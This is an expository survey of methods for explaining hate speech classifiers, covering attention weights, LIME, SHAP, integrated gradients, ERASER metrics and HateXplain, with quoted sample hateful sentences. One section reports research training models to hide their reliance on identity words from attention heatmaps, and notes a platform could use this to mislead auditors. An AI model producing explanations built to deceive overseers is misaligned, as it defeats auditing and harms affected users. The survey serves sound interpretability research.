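# Explaining hate speech classifier decisions: written reasoning, attention and attribution

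## Classifiers, explanations and how explanations are scored

A hate speech classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text, usually a social media post, to a category such as "hateful" or "non-hateful". Platforms use classifiers to find posts for removal or human review, and researchers use them to measure online abuse. Early systems matched posts against word lists or fitted simple statistical models. Most later ones are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and people cannot tell from the parameters why a classifier made a decision. Users whose posts are removed want a reason, as do the moderators who have to confirm the removal. There are also legal reasons to explain decisions. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) cites the "right to explanation" associated with the EU's data protection regulation, and *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) points to the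 transparency requirements of the Digital Services Act.

Definitions of hate speech vary. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, use a fairly standard one, which is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one, with groups defined by traits such as race, religion, sex and disability. HateCheck is a suite of 3,728 short test sentences, most of them written from templates in which only the identity term (the word that names the group) changes. One templated sentence is "I really can't stand women like you." It contains no slur or threat, but it insults one person on the basis of her sex. HateCheck also includes a harmless sentence that opens with the same four words, "I really can't stand cauliflower." To get both right, a classifier has to detect what the speaker can't stand and how the two halves of the sentence fit together.

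One classifier that Röttger and colleagues tested correctly labelled 34.9% of the template sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% of the same sentences about each of the other six groups. Someone who saw only the labels would know that something was wrong but would have to guess the cause.

### What goes in and what comes out

Two sorts of model do this work. An encoder classifier reads the whole post at once and outputs class probabilities, with no text. The usual example is BERT, a network that Google released in 2018, and Mathew and colleagues set it up for hate speech in the usual way. The program splits the post into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts a special marker in front, and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then revise these lists in turn, each layer mixing into every token some information from the others. After the last layer the marker's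 list stands for the post as a whole, and a small added layer converts it into one raw score z for each class. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(class j) = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

For the sentence about women, the classifier might output 0.90 for hateful, 0.07 for offensive and 0.03 for normal (invented numbers). The user gets only these three numbers. Developers first have to train the network on thousands of posts that people have labelled.

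A large language model (LLM) generates text one token at a time, each token depending on the prompt and on everything generated so far. It can classify hate speech from an instruction alone, without special training for the task. Hu and Lee gave seven LLMs a definition of hate speech, asked for a decision with an explanation and the conclusion at the end, and warned against relying too heavily on keywords. The label is a word in the output. An operator with access to the model's internals can look up its probability, but most users see only the word. In the same run, the model can also produce a paragraph of reasons in fluent English at almost no extra cost. Much of the difficulty with LLM explanations arises because these reasons look like a report on how the model arrived at the label, when it may have arrived at it some other way.

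### Five kinds of explanation for one sentence

Suppose that a model has labelled "I really can't stand women like you." hateful. What could stand next to the label as an explanation?

When a transformer layer updates a token, it takes a share of information from every token in the post. These shares are the attention weights, and they sum to one. Researchers usually use the special marker's shares, because the marker's list decides the label. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) write this as r_i = A_{0,i}, where A is the table of shares for one layer and one attention head (one of several parallel mixing units in the layer) and row 0 belongs to the marker. They also try the average over all rows. Either way, each word gets a number, perhaps 0.30 for "women" and 0.20 for "stand" (these numbers are also invented). BERT has twelve heads in each of twelve layers,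 which gives 144 tables for each post, so researchers have to choose which to use.

Attribution also gives each word a number, but the number estimates how much the word contributes to the output. The simplest way to calculate it is to delete a word such as "women", run the classifier again and measure how far the probability of "hateful" falls. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. LIME, which most of the comparisons use, deletes many random combinations of words and fits a simple model to the results. Unlike attention weights, attribution scores can be negative, which means that the word counts against the label.

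Some systems pick out the words themselves. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) includes among its baselines a design in which one network selects a few words and another produces the label from those words alone. If the selection is "can't stand women", the second network received nothing else from the post, so DeYoung and colleagues treat such selections as faithful by construction. The selection doesn't explain why the first network, which received the whole post, chose those words. With an LLM the procedure is much looser, because the user asks which words made the post hateful and the model lists some, but no mechanism ties the list to whatever produced the label.

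A written rationale can state a meaning that no word in the post expresses. For the running example, it might read: "The post expresses contempt for women as a group and presents the person addressed as typical of them." One post in *HARE* (2023), a project on step-by-step explanations of hate speech, begins "i can't stand these" and goes on to mock grown women. The human annotation beside it reads, in part, "women are childish", a statement that no set of highlighted words could convey. In *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that scores on words fall short for a large class of texts whose harm lies in what they imply. However, when a model writes its rationale after the label, the rationale cannot have played any part in producing that label.

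A reasoning trace comes before the label. In HARE's examples, the generated text goes through a post in steps (it compares women to an object, this is dehumanizing) and then concludes that the post "can be considered offensive". An LLM's next word depends on all the words before it, so a trace can influence the label that follows, but it doesn't have to. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) includes an LLM's answer about a sentence in which a man buys a packet of cigarettes, described with a British slang word that is also a slur against gay men. The output cites two numbered rules from the prompt, one on harmless words that look like slurs and one on neutral statements that name a protected group, and then correctly labels the sentence as not hateful. The rule about protected groups hardly fits a sentence about cigarettes and may have had no effect on the label,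 but the trace alone doesn't show whether it did.

### HateXplain

Judging whether a model marks the right words requires a reference for which words are right. For English hate speech, nearly everyone uses HateXplain, the dataset that Mathew and colleagues published with their paper. It has 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a network with a reputation for far-right content. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the group under attack. Majority vote gave 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts. The researchers excluded the remaining 919 posts from their analysis because the three workers each chose a different class.

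When the majority had labelled a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers also marked the words that justified the label. Papers call these markings human rationales, but "human highlights" is harder to confuse with written rationales. Workers marked about 5.5 tokens per post on average, and the average post has 23.4 tokens. Posts labelled normal have no highlights, so the dataset contains no human explanation of why a post is acceptable.

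Agreement on the labels was modest. Mathew and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and note that this is well above other hate speech datasets. Muscato and colleagues give 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights. For many posts, then, the "correct" answer is the view of two people out of three. HateCheck's annotators agreed almost perfectly (0.93 on a related measure, Fleiss' kappa), but its designers had tried to write clear cases and threw out the doubtful ones.

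When workers disagree about which words to highlight, the reference answer can lose the words that explain the label. Suppose three workers mark the running example. One marks "can't stand women", another marks "women like you", and the third marks only "women". All three have understood the sentence, but the usual majority rule keeps a word only if more than half of the workers marked it, which leaves just "women". The official human explanation for the label is then a single identity term, which would work equally well as an explanation for calling "I love women." hateful. Muscato and colleagues compare this rule with alternatives, including the union of all the markings and a graded score that gives each word its share of the votes.

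Mathew and colleagues found their posts by searching with lists of abusive words, and this shows in the vocabulary, where three words, two of them slurs, appear in 30% of the hateful posts. A test on this dataset is therefore largely a test on overt abuse, where marking the slur is often enough. Implicit hate and mild sentences like the running example probably make up a smaller share of the dataset than of what moderators see. Women are the most frequent target among the offensive posts but are not in the top three among the hateful ones, so it is far from certain whether the HateXplain workers would have labelled "I really can't stand women like you" offensive or hateful.

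### Plausible and faithful

Overlap with human highlights measures an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led the model to its decision. Researchers had often conflated the two.

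An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that developers add to a finished classifier and train on explanations written by people. Its output will resemble those explanations regardless of how the classifier made its decision. Suppose the classifier labels the running example hateful only because it contains the word "women", and the generator writes that the post shows contempt for women as a group. A moderator would accept that explanation, but couldn't tell from it that the classifier would also flag "I love women."

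The same defect can also make a faithful explanation unconvincing. The classifier that did so badly on sentences about women also correctly labelled only 21.7% of HateCheck's positive statements, such as "I love immigrants". Röttger and colleagues suspect that it relies on crude keyword rules, though tests of inputs and outputs cannot prove this. If they are right, a faithful explanation for flagging "I love immigrants" would mark the word "immigrants" and little else. Readers would not accept this as a reason, but a developer would need to know it.

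Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could tell how the model had reached its decision would not need the explanation. They also reject users' performance with explanations as evidence of faithfulness, and use an imaginary system to show why. The system highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. So an explanation may not be faithful even when a study reports that it helped moderators.

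They are equally wary of designs that supposedly explain themselves, such as attention, and think the label "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other claim. But they do not think strict faithfulness is attainable. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads. They would instead assess how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of input.

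### The ERASER measures

DeYoung and colleagues defined measures for both ideas in ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. None of the datasets is about hate speech, but Mathew and colleagues applied the measures to HateXplain, and most later work on the subject reports the same four.

Two of them compare the words the model marked, M, with the words people marked, H. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

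IoU = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

A marking counts as a match if its IoU with a human one is above 0.5. IoU F1 is then calculated from the matches:

precision = matched model markings / all model markings

recall = matched human markings / all human markings

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Token F1 uses the same last line but counts single words, so precision is |M ∩ H| / |M| and recall is |M ∩ H| / |H|.

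Suppose the human highlight is "can't stand women" and the model has marked "stand", "women" and "you". Two words are in both sets and four are in either, so the IoU is 0.5. This is not above the threshold, so the model gets no credit. Precision and recall on single words are both 2/3, and so is the Token F1. A difference of one word on a short highlight can turn a match into a miss, which is partly why IoU F1 on HateXplain tends to be far below Token F1. Both scores measure plausibility. A high score on either shows that the model marked the words people marked, but not whether it used those words.

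DeYoung and colleagues measure faithfulness by running the model again on altered text. Here m(x) is the probability of the predicted class on the full post x, r is the set of marked words, and x∖r is the post without them.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose the model's probability is 0.90 on the full text, 0.25 with the marked words removed, and 0.85 with only the marked words kept (all three figures are invented). Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Removing the marked words eliminated most of the model's confidence, so they mattered. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, which means the marked words alone nearly reproduce the original result. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, which makes tables easy to misread. Neither calculation uses human highlights, so both work just as well on posts that the model got wrong.

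Sufficiency can also fall below zero. This happens when the model is more confident with the marked words alone than with the whole post, so the words left out were, on balance, lowering the probability. For example, a classifier might wrongly call HateCheck's harmless sentence "No Muslim deserves to die" hateful with probability 0.70, and an explanation might mark every word except "No". If the marked words alone score 0.95, sufficiency is −0.25. This is an excellent result if lower is better, yet the explanation has left out the one word that should have changed the decision. Several of the sufficiency scores in the HateXplain paper are negative, and Mathew and colleagues name the model with the lowest, −0.082, as the best on this measure. It seems safer to treat zero as the target, and a clearly negative value as a sign that the explanation has left out evidence against the label.

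Both measures depend on how many words count as marked. Attention and attribution give every word a score, so the researcher has to choose how many of the top-ranked words to keep. DeYoung and colleagues either keep as many as an average human highlight contains or average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. On HateXplain the rule is the top five tokens. That is about a fifth of a 23-token post, but the running example has only seven words, so almost any method that keeps five of them will score well on sufficiency.

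Deletion also assumes that words contribute separately. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind all tests of this type, without endorsing it. It fails for "I really can't stand women like you", at least for a human reader, because removing either "can't stand" or "women" removes the hostility to women. Scoring each word means splitting an effect that the two phrases have only in combination.

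A low sufficiency score may reflect the model more than the explanation, so DeYoung and colleagues also assigned random importance scores to words. On film reviews, which the classifier labelled very accurately, random scores gave a sufficiency of 0.330, leaving a good method plenty of room to do better. On yes/no questions that the model answered poorly, random scores gave 0.005, which is close to perfect even though they explain nothing.

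## Attention weights as an explanation

A transformer already calculates attention weights when it classifies a text, so showing them as a heatmap takes almost no extra computation. Because of how the transformer calculates its output, a word with a high attention weight may not have led to the label, but a moderator who sees "women" in dark red will naturally conclude that it did.

### From queries and keys to a new token

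*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the form of attention that BERT and most LLMs use. An attention head multiplies each token's list of numbers by three learned matrices to get three shorter lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. One token's query and another's key determine how much of the second token's value goes into the head's output for the first.

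To update "women", the head calculates the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the post, including its own. It divides each result by the square root of d_k, the length of a key (64 in BERT). Without the division, long keys would produce large scores and softmax would tend to give nearly all the weight to one token. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

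α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d_k) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d_k)

output_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Row i of the attention matrix A holds token i's attention weights over all the tokens, and column j holds the weight on token j from every row.

A BERT layer runs twelve heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. *Attention-based transformer models for image captioning across languages* (2025), a survey, gives the formula for combining them:

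MultiHead = Concat(head_1, …, head_h) W^O

The layer joins the twelve outputs end to end and multiplies them by another learned matrix, W^O. It then adds the token's old list to the result, a step called a residual connection. A small feed-forward network processes each token separately, also with a residual connection. The next layer repeats these steps on the new lists.

### Reading off a score

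This invented table shows one head's weights for the running example, cut down to the special marker and three words.

| Token being updated | from marker | from "stand" | from "women" | from "you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marker | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "stand" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "women" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "you" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If the researcher uses the marker's row, "women" has the highest weight at 0.30, followed by "stand" at 0.20. Averaging each column over all four rows gives "stand" 0.40 and "women" 0.25. The darkest word in the heatmap changes even though the head, the post and the label are the same. In tests by Muscato and colleagues, averaging did better on HateXplain, while the marker's row did better on HateBRXplain, a dataset of Portuguese Instagram comments.

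*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir et al., 2025) uses the marker's row in layer 8, head 7. It reports little difference between heads, or between layers 6 and 11, but only in models whose attention was trained to match human highlights. In ordinary BERT, that head's weights have a correlation of −0.084 with the highlights on HateXplain and a Token F1 of 0.122. The paper also lists a Token F1 of 0.497 for BERT's attention from earlier work, again without such training. Some of that gap may come from how each team decided which words counted as marked, but a fourfold difference is a reason to distrust any single score for BERT's attention.

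Individual heatmaps are hard to judge too. One example from Eilertsen and colleagues is "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants". Ordinary BERT gives its highest weights to "you" (0.286), "go" (0.160) and "back" (0.120), while the trained model gives the most weight to "all" and "hate". Eilertsen and colleagues present this as an improvement because annotators had chosen "all" and "hate". A reader might well prefer "go back" because it expresses the hostility.

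### Why a large weight can have a small effect

The head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and these vectors differ in size. If the vector for "women" has length 1 and the one for "stand" has length 3 (invented numbers), the weights of 0.30 and 0.20 become contributions of 0.30 and 0.60. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the size of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. Earlier studies had reported that BERT attends heavily to special tokens such as the marker, but those tokens contributed little once vector size was included. This matters for hate speech heatmaps because the marker can take most of a row. For a Portuguese post that translates as "It could only be a woman driving like that", Eilertsen and colleagues report a weight of 0.633 on the marker itself in a model without attention training.

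Residual connections bypass attention. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads to the marker's existing list of numbers, so evidence that reached the marker in layer 5 can still affect the label without appearing in a heatmap of the last layer, layer 12, which shows only what that layer added.

The columns are also tied less clearly to single words than they appear to be. By layer 8, the list of numbers at the position of "women" contains information from the rest of the sentence. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to trace this mixing and found it heavy, although most positions still kept enough information to identify their original word. A late layer could therefore put a weight of 0.30 on "women" because that position now carries information from "can't stand".

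Brunner and colleagues also proved that when a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have numbers, infinitely many sets of weights lead to exactly the same output. This result hardly applies to short posts. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the output determines the weights uniquely if the number of tokens is no greater than the length of the value vector. That length is 64 in BERT, and the average HateXplain post has about 23 tokens. The same paper argues that the proof ignores how queries and keys generate the weights, so the model may be unable to produce many of the alternatives. For longer texts, Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. The remaining numbers no longer form proportions, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different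 correction to fix this.

### Rollout and norm-based corrections

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to deal with residual connections and mixing. It mixes each layer's table half and half with the identity matrix I, which stands for a token keeping its own content, and then multiplies the tables from the bottom layer to the top:

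Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

R = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1

Suppose a model has two layers, both with the invented table above. The marker's adjusted row is 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05. After multiplication, the marker receives 0.20 from "stand" and 0.21 from "women", so "women" almost loses the clear lead it had in the raw weights. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the multiplication as a sum over paths. One path from "stand" to the marker runs through "women" and contributes 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, which would have counted toward "women" in the raw heatmap.

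Rollout splits weight equally between attention and the residual by convention, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls unjustified. It also ignores the size of the value vectors. Later norm-based methods measure both the split and the vector sizes, along with the normalisation step inside each layer. A study using one of these methods found that residuals and normalisation largely cancel the mixing within a layer. Mixing may still be heavy overall, since small exchanges can add up over twelve layers.

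The scores are still not specific to a label. Rollout gives each post one set of positive numbers, whether the question is why the post is hateful or why it might be acceptable. Even the "No" in "No Muslim deserves to die" gets a positive share. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines attention with gradients to get a separate map for each class. It also criticizes the rollout paper for testing the method only against scores derived from BERT itself and comparing it only with raw attention.

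### "Attention is not Explanation"

The best-known argument about attention began with simpler models. In these, a recurrent network (usually a BiLSTM) processes the text word by word in both directions, carrying information along. A single attention layer then takes a weighted sum of the network's outputs at each word position, and a final layer turns the sum into a label. There is only one row of weights, so there is no layer or head to choose.

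Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights that explain a decision should agree with other measures of word importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by the effect of deleting each word, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Attention and gradients correlated at 0.45 on tweets about drug side effects, the dataset most like hate speech data in length and source, and at about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to 0.71 and about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network had lowered the correlations because it mixes information from different words before attention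 is applied.

They then kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. In one test, they shuffled the weights for each text 100 times. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. The difference was often close to the maximum possible. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", yet the model scored the review 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

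The main exception was a set of hospital records in which a few words reliably indicate diabetes. Changing the attention weights on those records did change the prediction. The same may be true of posts with an unmistakable slur, so attention could look like a better explanation on HateXplain, which contains many slurs, than on sentences like "I really can't stand women like you."

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that a high weight identifies what matters to the attention layer itself. They set weights to zero, rescaled the rest and ran the final layer again on newsgroup-style topic questions and on product, restaurant and film reviews. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of the documents, neither removal changed the decision.

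They then removed items in order of weight until the decision flipped, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. If attention ranked items well, few removals should have been needed. In every model that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Many of the recurrent models kept their decision until most of the items were removed. Models that mixed each word only with its close neighbours flipped sooner, and in models with no mixing, attention did as well as gradients or better. Like Jain and Wallace's results, this suggests that mixing is the main reason attention ranks items poorly.

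### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had found, but not their argument from substitute weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters, so they had not shown that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that several explanations can be valid at once, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

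*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) proposed checks that a researcher can run before trusting the weights. The simplest is to train a model with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets, this barely changed the F1 score (0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), and the paper concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights helped there. Another check is to retrain the model with eight random seeds and see how much the weights vary when nothing is deliberately altering them. They were stable on short film reviews but close to arbitrary for patients without diabetes. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found that attention could change drastically with the seed on some datasets.

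They also took the attention weights from the recurrent model and used them in a much simpler network that processes each word on its own. On long film reviews, the simple network reached an F1 of 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. Finally, they trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, though the differences were smaller than Jain and Wallace's. When they gave these adversarial weights to the simple network, its F1 on the same reviews dropped to 0.700.

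This is good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on words that are useful for the task. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a word can be useful to a different network without having driven this one's decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. It is unclear how widely this concern applies, since *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that the same training method failed to produce different weights on question answering or inference tasks.

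### Hiding an identity term

For hate speech, the most relevant experiment comes from Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. Their method adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − attention on forbidden words)

The penalty is zero when forbidden words receive no attention, and it grows without limit as their share of attention approaches one. The coefficient λ controls the penalty's weight.

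One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a useful clue. The forbidden words were gender indicators such as "Ms." and "she". Originally, the BERT head that attended most to these words put 99.7% of its attention on them. Training with the penalty cut that figure to below 0.001%, while accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 97.1%. A BERT model without access to the gender words reached only 95.0% accuracy. On a second task, identifying a person's gender from pronouns, BERT's accuracy stayed at 99.9% with almost no attention on the pronouns, compared with 72.8% when it had no pronouns to use.

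Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students heatmaps from recurrent versions of the occupation model. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, although the model still relied on gender. They rated the manipulated heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial weights scored 1.00, because they usually put all the attention on one meaningless word.

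The models got round the penalty in different ways. In the recurrent network, information about gender moved to neighbouring words before the attention layer, and the model still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time when Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on the pronouns to zero. The simplest model couldn't move information between words, so it made the vectors for gender words larger to compensate for their tiny weights. A platform could presumably use the same method to hide from an auditor that its hate speech classifier flags posts because they contain "women" or "Muslims", since its heatmaps would show little weight on those words. However, the models in the experiment were deliberately trained to do this, so it doesn't show that classifiers hide identity terms by accident.

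### From recurrent networks to BERT

Only Pruthi and colleagues tested BERT, and they restricted it so that forbidden and permitted words could not exchange information inside the layers. Serrano and Smith say that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently from the attention they tested, so their percentages and Jain and Wallace's correlations don't transfer to a transformer. The explanation for those results probably still applies, though. Attention tracked importance well where words stayed separate and badly where the network had already mixed information between them, and every BERT layer after the first works on mixed tokens. BERT also has residual connections and 144 attention tables, so words can influence the output in more ways that any one heatmap doesn't show.

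Still, attention in BERT carries some information about which words matter to the model. In Eilertsen and colleagues' scores for ordinary BERT on HateXplain, removing the words with the highest attention gives a comprehensiveness of 0.447, compared with 0.436 for words chosen by LIME. LIME does better on sufficiency, with 0.008 against 0.057. By these measures, the two methods find words of similar importance to the model, at least on posts where abusive vocabulary makes the task easy. Muscato and colleagues still use attention as their explanation in 2026, but warn that it may not reflect the model's reasoning.

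### Models that generate text

Most LLMs use the same queries, keys and values with a causal mask, which removes all later tokens before softmax. In the running example, "women" can attend to "stand", but not the reverse. These models have no special token that collects information from the whole post for a classifier. The nearest equivalent is the last position before the label, because the model predicts the label word from there.

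The mask makes averaging attention weights over rows misleading. With four tokens, a head that spreads its weight equally over the tokens available to it gives the first token 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in successive rows, an average of 0.52. The fourth token receives weight only in its own row and averages 0.06. A heatmap of these averages would show the first token as about eight times as important as the last, a difference due entirely to the mask.

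Many heads also give most of their weight to the first token regardless of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. Softmax forces the weights to sum to one, so a head must assign weight even when no token is relevant to what it computes. Putting that weight on the first token has little effect on the output because the token's value vector tends to be small. The usual remedy is to drop the first token and rescale the other weights, but this can exaggerate trivial differences. For example, if the first token has a weight of 0.95 and "women" has 0.02, rescaling raises the weight of "women" to 0.40.

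The researcher also has to choose which generated token to explain. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a common size for a small LLM, produces 1,024 rows of attention weights per generated token. If the label comes first, the rows used to generate the word "hateful" seem the obvious choice. If the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before the label, those rows may give most of their weight to the reasoning and very little to the post. The researcher would then have to trace each step of the reasoning back to the post through rows with the same defects. The prompt can also draw weight away from the post, since it often contains a definition of hate speech with its own list of protected groups.

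Recent evidence on generative models comes mostly from outside hate speech. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention to predict how removing a region of an image would affect a model that reasons about the image in text. It argues that this can work because attention weights scale both what each region adds to the generated text and one of the main routes by which gradients flow back to the region. The paper offers this as an intuition and notes that it covers only one pathway, since residual connections and later layers can change the signal. It treats the effect of removal as the target, and attention as a way to estimate that effect with less computation. This is useful when there are many image regions and a long output, but for a sentence of seven words, a researcher can simply delete each word and run the model again.

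## Attribution by deletion and by gradients

Occlusion, which deletes each word in turn and runs the classifier again, goes wrong when one word's effect depends on another. Suppose a classifier gives "I really can't stand women like you" the following invented probabilities of being hateful, depending on which of two phrases are left in. The other words are always kept.

| Phrases kept | Probability of "hateful" |
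|---|---|
| "can't stand" and "women" | 0.90 |
| "women" only | 0.35 |
| "can't stand" only | 0.15 |
| neither | 0.05 |

Deleting "women" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.15, so "women" scores 0.75. "Can't stand" scores 0.55 by the same calculation. The two scores add up to 1.30, although deleting both phrases lowers the probability by only 0.85, because each phrase gets full credit for an effect that needs both. LIME and SHAP run the classifier on more combinations of words and divide the credit.

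### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME as a way to explain any classifier without access to its internals. It fits a linear model g to the classifier's outputs on many copies of a post with random words missing:

g(z) = w_0 + Σ_j w_j z_j

Here z_j is 1 if the copy keeps word j and 0 if it does not, and the weight w_j is the word's score. LIME chooses the weights that minimise

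Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the classifier's probability for a copy, π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original post, and Ω(g) penalises explanations that use many words.

For the running example, let π be 1 for the full post, 0.5 for each copy missing one phrase and 0.25 for the copy missing both, and ignore Ω. The best fit gives "women" 0.60 and "can't stand" 0.40, with w_0 at −0.15. The linear model then predicts 0.85 for the full post, close to the true 0.90. For the post without either phrase it predicts −0.15, which is impossible for a probability. A sum of separate scores can't reproduce an effect that depends on two phrases together, so LIME spreads the error over the copies, with smaller errors on those closest to the original.

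Keeping or deleting each of two phrases gives only four copies of a post, but doing the same with each of 23 words gives more than eight million. LIME therefore has to work from a random sample, and a second run can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that LIME users should not overlook.

SHAP divides the credit by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which splits a payoff among players who earned it together:

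φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

N is the set of all n words, S is any set of words without word i, and f(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S remain. The formula is equivalent to adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in output when word i is added. Two phrases can be added in two orders. "Women" raises the probability by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.75 if it comes second, so it scores 0.525. "Can't stand" raises it by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.55 if it comes second, so it scores 0.325. The scores sum to 0.85, which is exactly the difference in probability between the full post and the post without the two phrases.

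Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among methods that add up word scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores sum to the output being explained, an absent word scores zero, and a word's score does not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes more. They also found the weighting π that makes LIME's regression produce Shapley values. This method, Kernel SHAP, needs fewer runs of the classifier than a direct calculation, but for posts of ordinary length it still relies on a sample of the possible word deletions.

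The same four probabilities give "women" a score of 0.75, 0.60 or 0.525, depending on the method. None of these is a mistake, but a moderator who sees any of the three pairs of scores can't tell that the hostility depends on the combination of the two words.

### Integrated gradients

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients (the slopes of the output) for every word at once, which takes much less computation than deleting words one by one. But when a classifier is nearly certain, small changes to a word barely affect its output, so even a decisive word can have a gradient close to zero.

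Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to get round this. The method starts from a neutral input x′, such as a row of padding tokens, moves in a straight line to the actual post x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

F is the output for the class in question, x_i is one number in the input, and α runs from 0 at the neutral input to 1 at the post. Software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. Like Shapley values, the results sum to a known total, F(x) − F(x′).

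The researcher still has to combine the results for the token's 768 numbers into one score for "women". The sum or mean keeps the sign, which indicates whether the word counts for or against the label, while the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) keeps only the size.

### Attention and LIME on the same classifiers

Mathew and colleagues scored both attention and LIME on the same HateXplain classifiers. The results here are for classifiers trained on labels alone; training attention on human highlights changes the comparison. On BERT, the two methods had almost equal comprehensiveness, and LIME had better sufficiency. For a recurrent network with an attention layer, comprehensiveness was 0.278 for attention and 0.308 for LIME, while sufficiency was almost zero for attention and −0.075 for LIME.

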